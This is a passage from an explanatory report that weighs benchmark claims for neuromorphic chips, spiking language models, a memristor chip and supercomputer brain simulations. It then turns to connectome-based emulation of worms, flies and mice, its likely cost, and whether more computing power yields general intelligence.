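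The comparison may be unfair to neuromorphic hardware, because SpiNNaker's smallest features are nominally 130 nanometres across, while the RTX 4090's are 5. Senk and colleagues find that the speed of ordinary chips has grown with the inverse square of feature size. If SpiNNaker followed that rule, a modern version would beat every GPU in the table. SpiNNaker2 is a reason to doubt this extrapolation. Under the rule, its 22-nanometre process should give a 35-fold gain, but Senk and colleagues expect about a tenfold gain in density and energy efficiency.

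The energy figures are less comparable than the speeds. The IPU figure covers only the chips, while neuroAIx's includes external memory and other parts on the board. Counting only the FPGA would lower Lindqvist and Podobas's result from 21 to 9 nanojoules, below the IPU's 13. All of these systems use far more energy than the brain. Senk and colleagues put a synaptic event in the brain at 19 to 760 femtojoules, so the IPU uses between 17,000 and 700,000 times as much.

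The older BrainScaleS system, an analogue machine, might do better. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses about 12 nanojoules per event, but so far it has only had room for a scaled-down version of the model. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the full model would need more than 2,000 chips.

The benchmark also leaves out most of what makes a brain useful, because the modelled tissue performs no task and its synapses don't learn. Giving every synapse in a population the same strength leaves the measured correlations unchanged, and some machines save memory by regenerating connections as needed. These shortcuts would fail if each synapse had to change with experience.

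### Ordinary AI on brain-inspired chips

In a test with an obvious use, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips (*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). The model suits the hardware because its weights take only three values (a positive number, its negative, and zero), so it needs no ordinary matrix multiplication. It also keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back over all of it, so its speed doesn't depend on the length of the text.

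Abreu and colleagues compared it with two conventional models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens:

| | Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | Jetson, Llama-type, 400 million | Jetson, Qwen, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 12.8–15.2 | 12.6–15.4 |
| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 719–1,200 | 785–1,200 |
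| Reading a prompt, tokens per second | 6,632 | 849–3,153 | 627–3,861 |
| Reading a prompt, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 6.8–11.7 | 4.4–17.9 |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as Qwen, using about half the energy. When processing input text, it used only 16 percent less energy than Qwen did at its best length.

The Jetson and Loihi 2 ran different models, and the Jetson's used 16-bit numbers while Loihi 2's used 8-bit weights. The Loihi figures also omit the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers. The final layer alone would need about seven more chips. The Loihi model also did worse on six multiple-choice tests, averaging about 40 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent, while a Qwen model of the size tested on the Jetson scored 51 percent.

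Abreu and colleagues also ran the 370-million-parameter model on an H100, which generated only 13 tokens a second at about 10,000 millijoules each. This is a poor baseline. The model's weights take up 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second, so the program ran at 0.3 percent of the speed the memory allows. An H100 would also normally serve many users at once.

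After testing a single chip, the researchers estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per written token, but the 24-chip system used seven times that. They expect further tuning to close much of the gap. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* calculates its later gains by using the earlier measurements to estimate how much time a sparser model would save.

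Intel's efficiency figure for Hala Point, 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, needs similar care. An H100 reaches about 3 trillion at peak. But Intel measured Hala Point on an artificial 14,784-layer network that was fed random noise, with nine-tenths of its connections missing and only a tenth of its neurons active. Hala Point's advertised top speed is 20 quadrillion operations a second, but it can process only 380 trillion synapses a second, so most of the 20 quadrillion are probably operations it skipped. Skipping operations is an advantage if a useful network can be that sparse, but a test on random noise can't show whether one can.

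IBM's NorthPole, which does not use spikes, has a stronger record on ordinary networks. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a V100, a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. The network, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights and fits easily in the chip's own memory. The following year, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole chips, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 used about 17 times as much energy per token on a model one-eighth the size, although NorthPole was serving many users and its figure covers only the cards. IBM's claim of a 73-fold efficiency advantage over GPUs applies when the GPU is run for its fastest response time, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

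### Spiking language models

The largest spiking language models have run mainly on GPUs. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built the models in *SpikingBrain*, which have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Because they started from a trained model, they needed only about 2 percent of the usual training data. They used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

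SpikingBrain became known for starting its answer to a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a conventional model. The speedup comes from methods that any GPU model can use without spikes. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain model mostly avoids this by combining a running summary of the prompt with comparisons to only the last 4,000 or so tokens, so its work grows in proportion to the length.

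The spikes could provide a separate energy saving because 69 percent of the possible spikes don't occur, but only on a chip that skips the computation for those missing spikes. On a GPU, the model uses whole numbers instead of spikes. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the benefit for a newer model with 5 billion parameters by simulating a circuit. The simulated circuit used 46 to 48 percent less power than a comparable circuit for ordinary 8-bit numbers. This comparison is fairer than one with a 16-bit GPU, but nobody has measured the saving on a finished chip running the whole model.

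Two other projects from 2026 extend spikes to larger models. In one of them, *SpikeMLLM*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) converted models that handle both pictures and text to use spikes. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and its average score was within 1.2 percent of the original's. They also designed a circuit for such models and report 25.8 times the power efficiency of a GPU using 16-bit numbers.

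Their method shows how thin the line between a spike and an ordinary number has become. With ordinary spike counts, 16 different values take 15 steps. Xu, Qin and colleagues make the spikes in successive steps count for 1, 2 and 4, and give them a positive or negative sign. The number 5 then becomes

$$1 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 5$$

This is binary notation, sent one digit at a time. Three steps and a sign can express every whole number from −7 to 7, as a 4-bit number does in a conventional chip. A GPU running a 4-bit model would therefore be a better comparison than one running a 16-bit model.

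Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, compare their models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, with 4-bit versions. They report that their models use up to 13 times less energy with similar accuracy, and present the work as a guide for designing future chips. Savings that large would be important if they could be achieved on real hardware, but Yan and colleagues found that moving spikes around on such hardware can use as much energy as the simpler arithmetic saves.

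Darwin Monkey has also run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The machine's builders say it handled reasoning, writing and mathematics, but Live Science does not report its speed, energy use or test scores. In all of these projects, the models got their abilities from conventional training. Converting them to spikes may make them cheaper to run, but it does not show that a brain-like architecture makes a machine more intelligent.

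### Smaller and stranger jobs

Loihi 2's most convincing energy savings come from small networks that handle one input at a time. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes a network that detects unusual sounds from a machine. Loihi 2 used 126 times less energy per sample than a V100-series GPU and 474 times less than an Intel processor. These ratios count only "dynamic" energy, the extra energy a chip uses while it is working. Loihi 2's total energy was about 20 times its dynamic energy, partly because the system had 16 chips and the network needed only 74 cores, fewer than one chip contains. Even so, Loihi 2's total energy was less than a sixth of the GPU's dynamic energy alone, a comparison that is unfair to Loihi 2.

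Simulations of small nervous systems show larger gains, but against weaker baselines. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports results for a roundworm with 302 neurons. Loihi 2 ran the full model 1,211 times as fast as NEURON, a general-purpose simulator, ran it on a Jetson board, and used less than 0.05 percent of the energy, mostly because it finished sooner. A GPU program written for this network might be far quicker than NEURON, so the ratio reflects specialised software as well as the chip. Sandia's fruit fly simulation ran more than 100 times as fast as on conventional hardware, with the biggest gains when few neurons were active.

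Sandia also uses neuromorphic machines for physics. One way to calculate how heat spreads through an object is to simulate many particles moving at random and count where they end up. Each particle needs only a little arithmetic and hardly interacts with the others, so thousands of small processors can share the work. Sandia's team has begun testing such calculations on its 175-million-neuron SpiNNaker2 machine, but has given no speed or energy comparison. Researchers there have also solved a standard engineering equation on Loihi 2, using a spiking network whose activity settles on the answer. The computing time fell almost in proportion to the number of cores used, which is evidence that the method scales well but not that it beats a good conventional program. Neither use has much to do with intelligence, but both could attract paying customers for the machines.

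### What "478 times faster than a GPU" means

In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University described a memristor chip in *Science*. Chik (2026) reported the claim about its speed in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*. The university made a stronger claim in *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026).

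The chip reconstructs the folded surface of the cortex, which could help surgeons navigate during an operation, but it doesn't simulate the brain's activity. A trained neural network gradually deforms a simple closed surface into the right shape. At each stage the program must set how far to move. Large steps cause errors and small ones waste time, so an ordinary program tries a step, checks the error and adjusts. Yang's team avoids much of this trial and error by controlling the drift in the memristors' conductance, normally a flaw, and using it to set the step size.

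*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports speeds 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, based on a combination of hardware measurements and simulations. Against other specialised hardware for the same kind of calculation, the advantage is 4 to 36 times in speed and 12 to 25 times in power. These smaller ratios better show what the new design contributes, since almost any chip built for a single job will beat a general-purpose one at that job.

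In a commentary on the paper, Zheng and Valov (2026), in *利用物理特性实现存内计算* ("Using physical properties for in-memory computing"), estimate that moving weights between memory and processor takes up about a quarter of the time on a conventional computer. Eliminating that quarter would make the calculation only a third faster:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.25} \approx 1.33$$

Most of the gain must therefore come from other changes, such as choosing the step size more quickly and using circuits built for this one task. Zheng and Valov add that the GPU comparison holds for the accuracy and surface detail the team chose, and that nobody yet knows how well the controlled drift works over a wide range of temperatures or long use.

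The "speed of the human brain" refers to delay. One round of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds, while signals in the cortex take tens of milliseconds. Computing a complete surface can take up to half a second. A pocket calculator also responds faster than a neuron, so the comparison doesn't show whether the chip can do as much computation as a brain. The result is a useful advance in medical imaging, but the A100 is still far better at nearly everything else.

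### Why few people use them

The commercial market for neuromorphic hardware is small. SpiNNcloud sells large machines to laboratories such as Sandia, and other companies sell tiny chips for sensors. Speck, a chip that combines a camera with a spiking network, draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. Ericsson is testing Loihi 2 for telecommunications. GPUs still bring in about 80 percent of the revenue from AI accelerators, and Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic chips aren't ready for production use with the largest models.

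People who work on neuromorphic computing tend to blame software, funding and the lack of a decisive application. SpiNNaker improved between 2018 and 2019 on the same chips, which supports the point about software. Most teams in the cortex benchmark had to write their own version of the model by hand. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2 before they could run a language model, whereas a GPU user can download one and start it in minutes.

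Brain-inspired machines have received far less funding than conventional data centres. SpiNNaker2 grew out of a European research project that cost about €1 billion over a decade, most of which went to other work. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day. No application of spiking networks has had success comparable to that of AlexNet, a deep-learning image classifier that won a major contest in 2012 and led researchers to train networks on GPUs.

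Sceptics reply that makers of GPUs and other mainstream chips adopt the useful ideas. These chips already use 4-bit numbers, and some can skip zeros if exactly two in every four weights are zero. Graphcore, Cerebras and Groq built AI chips with large memories beside the processors. Senk and colleagues, several of whom build neuromorphic machines, also see neuromorphic and conventional hardware converging as ordinary computers divide their work among ever more cores. A buyer who waits for the next GPU may get much of the benefit without rewriting any software.

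For large language models, the sceptics have the stronger case so far. The methods that helped on Loihi 2 (weights that need little computation and a fixed-size memory) and SpikingBrain's methods for long text all work on GPUs. But GPUs still handle irregular sparsity badly, and brain-like networks are irregularly sparse. In the 2023 cortex results, FPGAs with 28-nanometre features ran five times as fast as a GPU with 5-nanometre features and used about two-thirds of the energy per event. The anomaly detector's results suggest that this advantage can carry over to practical work when the network is small and the data arrive one sample at a time.

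Graphcore's history suggests that good hardware isn't enough. Its chips were designed for mainstream AI and now hold the cortex record, but they sold poorly against Nvidia's, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in 2024. A neuromorphic company has to compete with Nvidia too, and must also persuade customers to use a different kind of network.

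## Can a supercomputer simulate a whole human brain?

Supercomputers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, and perhaps as many synapses. At least two teams have run networks of 86 billion model neurons, far more than any brain-inspired machine can hold. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, so both teams chose individual connections at random, guided by brain scans. The networks produce plausible-looking spikes, but they can't learn and have no memories.

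### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt began in July 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. The project used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to model a small column of rat cortex, down to the flow of ions through each cell's membrane. In a 2009 talk, Markram said that researchers could build a model of the human brain within ten years. Blue Brain became the basis for the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme that began in 2013 and later led to SpiNNaker2.

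Neither Blue Brain nor the Human Brain Project simulated a whole human brain. Blue Brain's most important recent model represents part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses (reviewed by Zanichelli and colleagues). A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The Human Brain Project mostly delivered tools for other researchers. Its whole-brain software models the average behaviour of large groups of neurons, not individual cells (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, *Digital Twin Brain*, 2023).

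The Blue Brain team had no connectome to work from, so they inferred one. They filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of reconstructed neurons, formed connections wherever two cells' branches came close, and then removed enough connections to match the synapse density of real tissue. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and the model reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers had switched off selected neurons with light.

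The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model's connections are realistic only in a statistical sense. Testing such a model is also difficult, because many different combinations of settings can produce similar activity. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex had this problem. Researchers tuned its 52,000 detailed neurons to match measured firing rates, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But another study found that its pattern of electrical currents was wrong, and the modellers had to adjust the connections and add feedback from other brain areas.

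Models this detailed are also slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reports that one model of rat cortex needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is more than 800 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity.

### Reaching 86 billion neurons

Most of the largest simulations save time by using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple kind that neuromorphic chips use. In 2012, IBM came close to the human neuron count with a simulation of 65 billion such neurons and 16 trillion synapses, which ran 388 times slower than real time. A Japanese team later simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, holds most of the brain's neurons, but each neuron in the model has few connections.

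A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a model with the full 86 billion neurons, called the Digital Brain or Digital Twin Brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it from scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's senior author. An MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the team gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a second type of scan, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. The program then used these probabilities to choose the individual connections at random.

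The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about seven times a second on average, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Roughly doubling the firing rate from 7 to 15 added only about a fifth to the time, which suggests that much of the computation happens whether or not neurons fire. At the lowest of these firing rates, simulating the first year of a child's life would take 65 years.

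Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion synapses. But they gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum, which adds up to only about 24 trillion. The reported total is twice that, possibly because they counted different receptor types at the same connection separately.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 |
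| Cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 |
| Cortex, K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 4,100 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| Random network, Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 |
| CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 |

The simulated mouse cortex has about as many neurons as a real one, and running it took 145,728 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) of Japan's Fugaku. The Digital Brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons but ran on 3,503 nodes. The mouse simulation has fewer neurons because it models each one in far more detail, so the level of detail can affect the computing power needed as much as the size of the brain does.

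Researchers from Jülich in Germany and several Italian institutes wanted to simulate large networks while storing every synapse individually, which the Digital Brain does not do. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe a test for larger simulations, with 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They say that JUPITER, Jülich's new supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex.

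The JUPITER figure is an extrapolation. To estimate the needs of larger networks, the team had each of four GPUs build its share of a network as though thousands of others were building the rest. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but no spikes passed through the network. The largest network they ran had about one-ninetieth as many neurons as the projected one, and its wiring was completely random. Their most realistic model, of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque's cortex, had 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time.

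### Why CerebroSim uses one percent of its computer's speed

CerebroSim, from Sun Yat-sen University, is the largest of these simulations by number of synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine in 2026 and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 2.444 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Each node has a peak speed of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, so together they could in principle do

$$18{,}432 \times 120.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.22 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

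and the simulation used

$$\frac{2.444 \times 10^{16}}{2.22 \times 10^{18}} \approx 1.1\%$$

of that. LineShine does about as well on the sparse benchmark, which supports the view that a brain's workload is closer to a sparse problem than a dense one.

The processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. When a spike arrives, a processor has to find the neurons it affects, which are scattered across memory, but does only a little arithmetic on each. The simulation also uses the links between nodes inefficiently, because they work best with packets of several thousand bytes and the average spike message is only 357 bytes.

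*CerebroSim* describes two ways around this. The program bundles small messages going in the same direction, and it uses the time signals take to travel through a real brain. A spike in the model reaches its target after 76 time steps on average, so the program can send it in the background while the processors do other work. In tests against standard communication software, these changes made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. The paper reports a core computing time of just under 50 minutes for its largest run, but no real-time factor, so the program's speed can't be compared with the Digital Brain's.

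### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Memory is the other constraint. CerebroSim divides the neurons among about 295,000 processes. In a standard layout, every process would keep an index with an entry for each of the 86 billion neurons that might send it a spike. Even at four bytes per entry, the index would take 344 gigabytes per process, and each LineShine node has to fit 16 processes into 576 gigabytes. CerebroSim shortens the index by listing only the neurons that connect to that process.

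It can also avoid storing the synapses themselves. This relies on a pseudo-random number generator, which takes a starting number called a seed and produces a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if it connects a neuron to neurons 305, 88 and 9,140 once, it will do so every time. The simulation can then proceed as follows:

1. A neuron fires.
2. The program computes a seed from the neuron's number and other bookkeeping data.
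3. The generator uses the seed to recreate the neuron's connections, including the strength and delay of each one.
4. The program passes the spike on to those neurons and discards the list.

In a test on 144 nodes, the shorter index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the standard layout's, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 22 percent.

Like the similar shortcut in the cortex benchmark, this works only because the synapses never change. It also wouldn't work for a real person's wiring, because a random generator can't reproduce the connections particular to that person.

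### What the simulations leave out

A typical voxel in the Digital Brain's cortex is a three-millimetre cube containing about 800,000 neurons. The scans don't show which of those neurons connect to which, or even the direction in which signals travel along a bundle of fibres. A different random draw would produce trillions of different synapses and fit Feng's scans just as well, so countless other networks would be as much a copy of Feng's brain as the model is.

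Neither the Digital Brain nor CerebroSim includes learning. CerebroSim's developers say there is too little biological evidence to set learning rules for the whole brain. The Digital Brain also lacks signal delays and many types of receptor and ion channel. Both models omit the slow-acting chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and neither has a body to provide sensory input or carry out motor commands.

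The Fudan team did test their model against brain activity. They adjusted the strengths of its connections to make it follow Feng's scan signals while at rest, and reached an average correlation of 0.93. They fitted a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then drew the full network's settings from the same distributions. The high correlation mostly shows that the fitting worked, because the program had adjusted the model to match those same signals.

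In a second test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The team worked out what input would make the model's main visual area match the researcher's brain scan, fed in that input rather than the pictures, and let the activity spread. Averaged over the brain, the correlation between the model's activity and the real scan was 0.53. A statistical program trained on the real brain's responses then predicted the ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.58.

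This is better than chance and suggests that the large-scale wiring carries useful information about how activity spreads. But the model reproduced some of the pattern that resulted from a person seeing and judging, without doing either itself. Bossard and colleagues also point out that matching whole-brain signals doesn't identify a unique cause at the level of cells and molecules.

The evidence for CerebroSim is weaker. Its developers plotted spikes from 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic settings and described the epileptic firing as more irregular and clustered. They didn't compare either pattern with recordings from patients.

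### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues say that copying a particular brain requires recordings of its activity, a connectome, and a model fitted to both. The connectome shows which neurons can affect each other, but researchers need the recordings to work out how strong those effects are and how readily each neuron fires. They can also hold back some recordings to test the finished model.

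The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the limits of simulating a brain from its connectome alone. Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual worms. Yet BAAIWorm, a leading simulation from 2024, includes only 136 of the animal's 302 neurons and reproduces only the zigzag movement a worm uses to follow a chemical trail. Many worm maps miss some of the electrical synapses, and electron microscopes reveal little about the chemistry of the other synapses. Even between worms of the same age, 40 to 50 percent of the connections can differ.

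Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can study a preserved brain under a microscope for years, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive, usually with its head held still. The most common method for recording large groups of neurons makes them glow when calcium enters, but the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes in many cells.

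| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About half | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% | Imaged, but not fully checked |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | About 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Roughly 100 | Less than a millionth of the brain |

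The best zebrafish recordings capture only about one image a second. Mouse brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can show individual cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record every neuron in a mouse's brain at once. In humans, researchers have to use electrodes, which they can insert only when a patient is having brain surgery or has agreed to an implant.

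Passive recordings also leave cause and effect uncertain. If two neurons often fire together, one may be making the other fire, or a third may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what happens. A fruit fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test. But only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, so researchers with a connectome could concentrate on roughly two million.

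Models that rely on recordings alone need enormous amounts of data. One group trained a model on neural recordings from 284 worms, and it could predict neural activity for about 20 time steps. Based on how the model's errors shrank with more data, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Knowing the wiring should reduce the amount of data needed, but very few datasets include both the neural activity and the wiring of the same animal.

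Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple real-time model of a mouse's brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One modern GPU is fast enough, and a handful would have enough memory, although the links between them might slow the model down. If memory scales with the number of neurons, a similar model of a human brain would need about 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, and LineShine has about 13,000.

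### How good is the virtual fly?

A complete connectome has helped most with the fruit fly. For the model that Eon Systems later gave a body, Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from the connectome and used software predictions to determine which neurons excite their targets and which inhibit them. That left one number to adjust, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

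With that number fixed, they simulated activating or silencing other neurons and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives the accuracy as 95 percent, but the 91 percent figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

This result is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring determines much of what a circuit does. However, the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied behaviours with fairly direct paths from sensation to movement. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas many neurons in a real fly fire all the time. Nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with realistic background activity.

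Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring differently. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons with the connections of the fly's visual system, but didn't set the properties of each cell type in advance. Instead, they let the network learn them by training it to detect movement in film clips, as a developer would train an ordinary neural network. Although they hadn't fitted the network to recordings, its neurons developed many of the same responses as the fly's cells. If this works in other parts of the brain, researchers could use their knowledge of what a circuit does to make up for some missing recordings.

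Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body in March 2026, and its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the result as the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was already public and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the code linking the model to the body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), only a few neuron types steer the body; two control turning, one controls forward speed and one extends the mouthparts.

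Digitaltoo nevertheless called the result a biological brain running in silicon. The result does not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which Shiu, who now works at Eon, helped write.

The debate intensified in September, after researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States and their partners published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the available code and found that most of the demonstrations didn't run the full path from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had learned one song, couldn't play others,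 and made little use of what it saw.

Janelia's own researchers presented a more careful virtual fly at a conference in November 2026. They had connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. ScienceNet (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"), reports that when the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

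This fills in a part of the fly that Eon had replaced with separately trained controllers. The Janelia model also uses machine learning to set what the connectome doesn't specify, so it still needs testing on behaviour it wasn't trained to produce. Outside researchers were waiting for its release so they could try it themselves.

### What a mouse or a human would cost

To make a connectome, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Adjusted for inflation, the first roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to about $100, mainly because better software needs less human correction. In the fruit fly, human labour fell from 11 hours per neuron in an early project to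 19 minutes in the first complete brain.

A 165-fold fall in roughly 40 years means the cost has halved about every five years, while the cost of computing has been halving about every two years. The comparison is rough, since it uses different animals and only two data points, but it suggests that the data for an emulation have been getting cheaper much more slowly than the computers to run it.

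At $100 per neuron, the maps would cost

$$\text{mouse: } 7 \times 10^{7} \times \$100 = \$7 \text{ billion} \qquad \text{human: } 8.6 \times 10^{10} \times \$100 = \$8.6 \text{ trillion}$$

Mammals' neurons are longer and more complicated than a larval fish's, so with today's methods the true cost would probably be higher. In the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. For a human connectome to cost $10 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about 12 cents. That would take almost ten more halvings, or about 50 years at the past rate.

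The cost could fall faster than that. The latest tracing software reduces some important errors at least tenfold, which brings the cost of corrections down to about that of taking the images. Another method swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and it can also label proteins that electron microscopes don't show. The research non-profit E11 Bio has used it to give neurons distinctive combinations of proteins, like barcodes, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

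Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. Imaging the whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes. The images would fill about a billion gigabytes, and those of a human brain would fill at least 2,000 times as much, though compression could reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

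Since nobody can record a whole mammal's brain, the survey recommends starting with small animals. Researchers would measure activity, wiring and chemistry in the same individual worms, fish and flies, and use the data to learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply those rules to a mouse's connectome, and eventually to a human's. It is uncertain whether rules learned from flies would apply to mammals. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

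Eon Systems, which has a faster schedule, said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, with a human brain as the long-term goal. It could probably run a network of 70 million simple neurons by then, since others have run far larger ones. But the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is one cubic millimetre, and current projects are aiming for ten. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so Eon would almost certainly have to guess most of the wiring in a model finished by 2028.

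## Does more computing power produce general intelligence?

More computing power has reliably made AI systems better, but only when developers had methods that could use it. The supercomputers Blue Gene/L and Summit passed the lower estimates of the brain's computing power without becoming intelligent. The AI systems of 2026 can prove famous theorems, yet they fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from computing power, and this affects how soon they expect general intelligence.

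### Hardware, ideas, or both

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known case for computing power, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first, because computing power doesn't change much during a typical project. Over a longer period it grows enormously, and simpler methods that can use the extra power do better. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess, and statistical methods beat speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

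Sutton favours search and learning in particular, because both keep improving with more computation. He doesn't claim that a faster computer will become intelligent whatever program it runs.

Others think that ideas and software determine how fast AI advances, as McCarthy did when he joked about the missing Newtons and Einsteins. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits much of the improvement in early 2026 to symbolic tools that developers attached to language models, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers. If Marcus is right, larger models alone would not have produced the same gains, and nobody has shown that another trillion dollars of hardware would sustain the trend.

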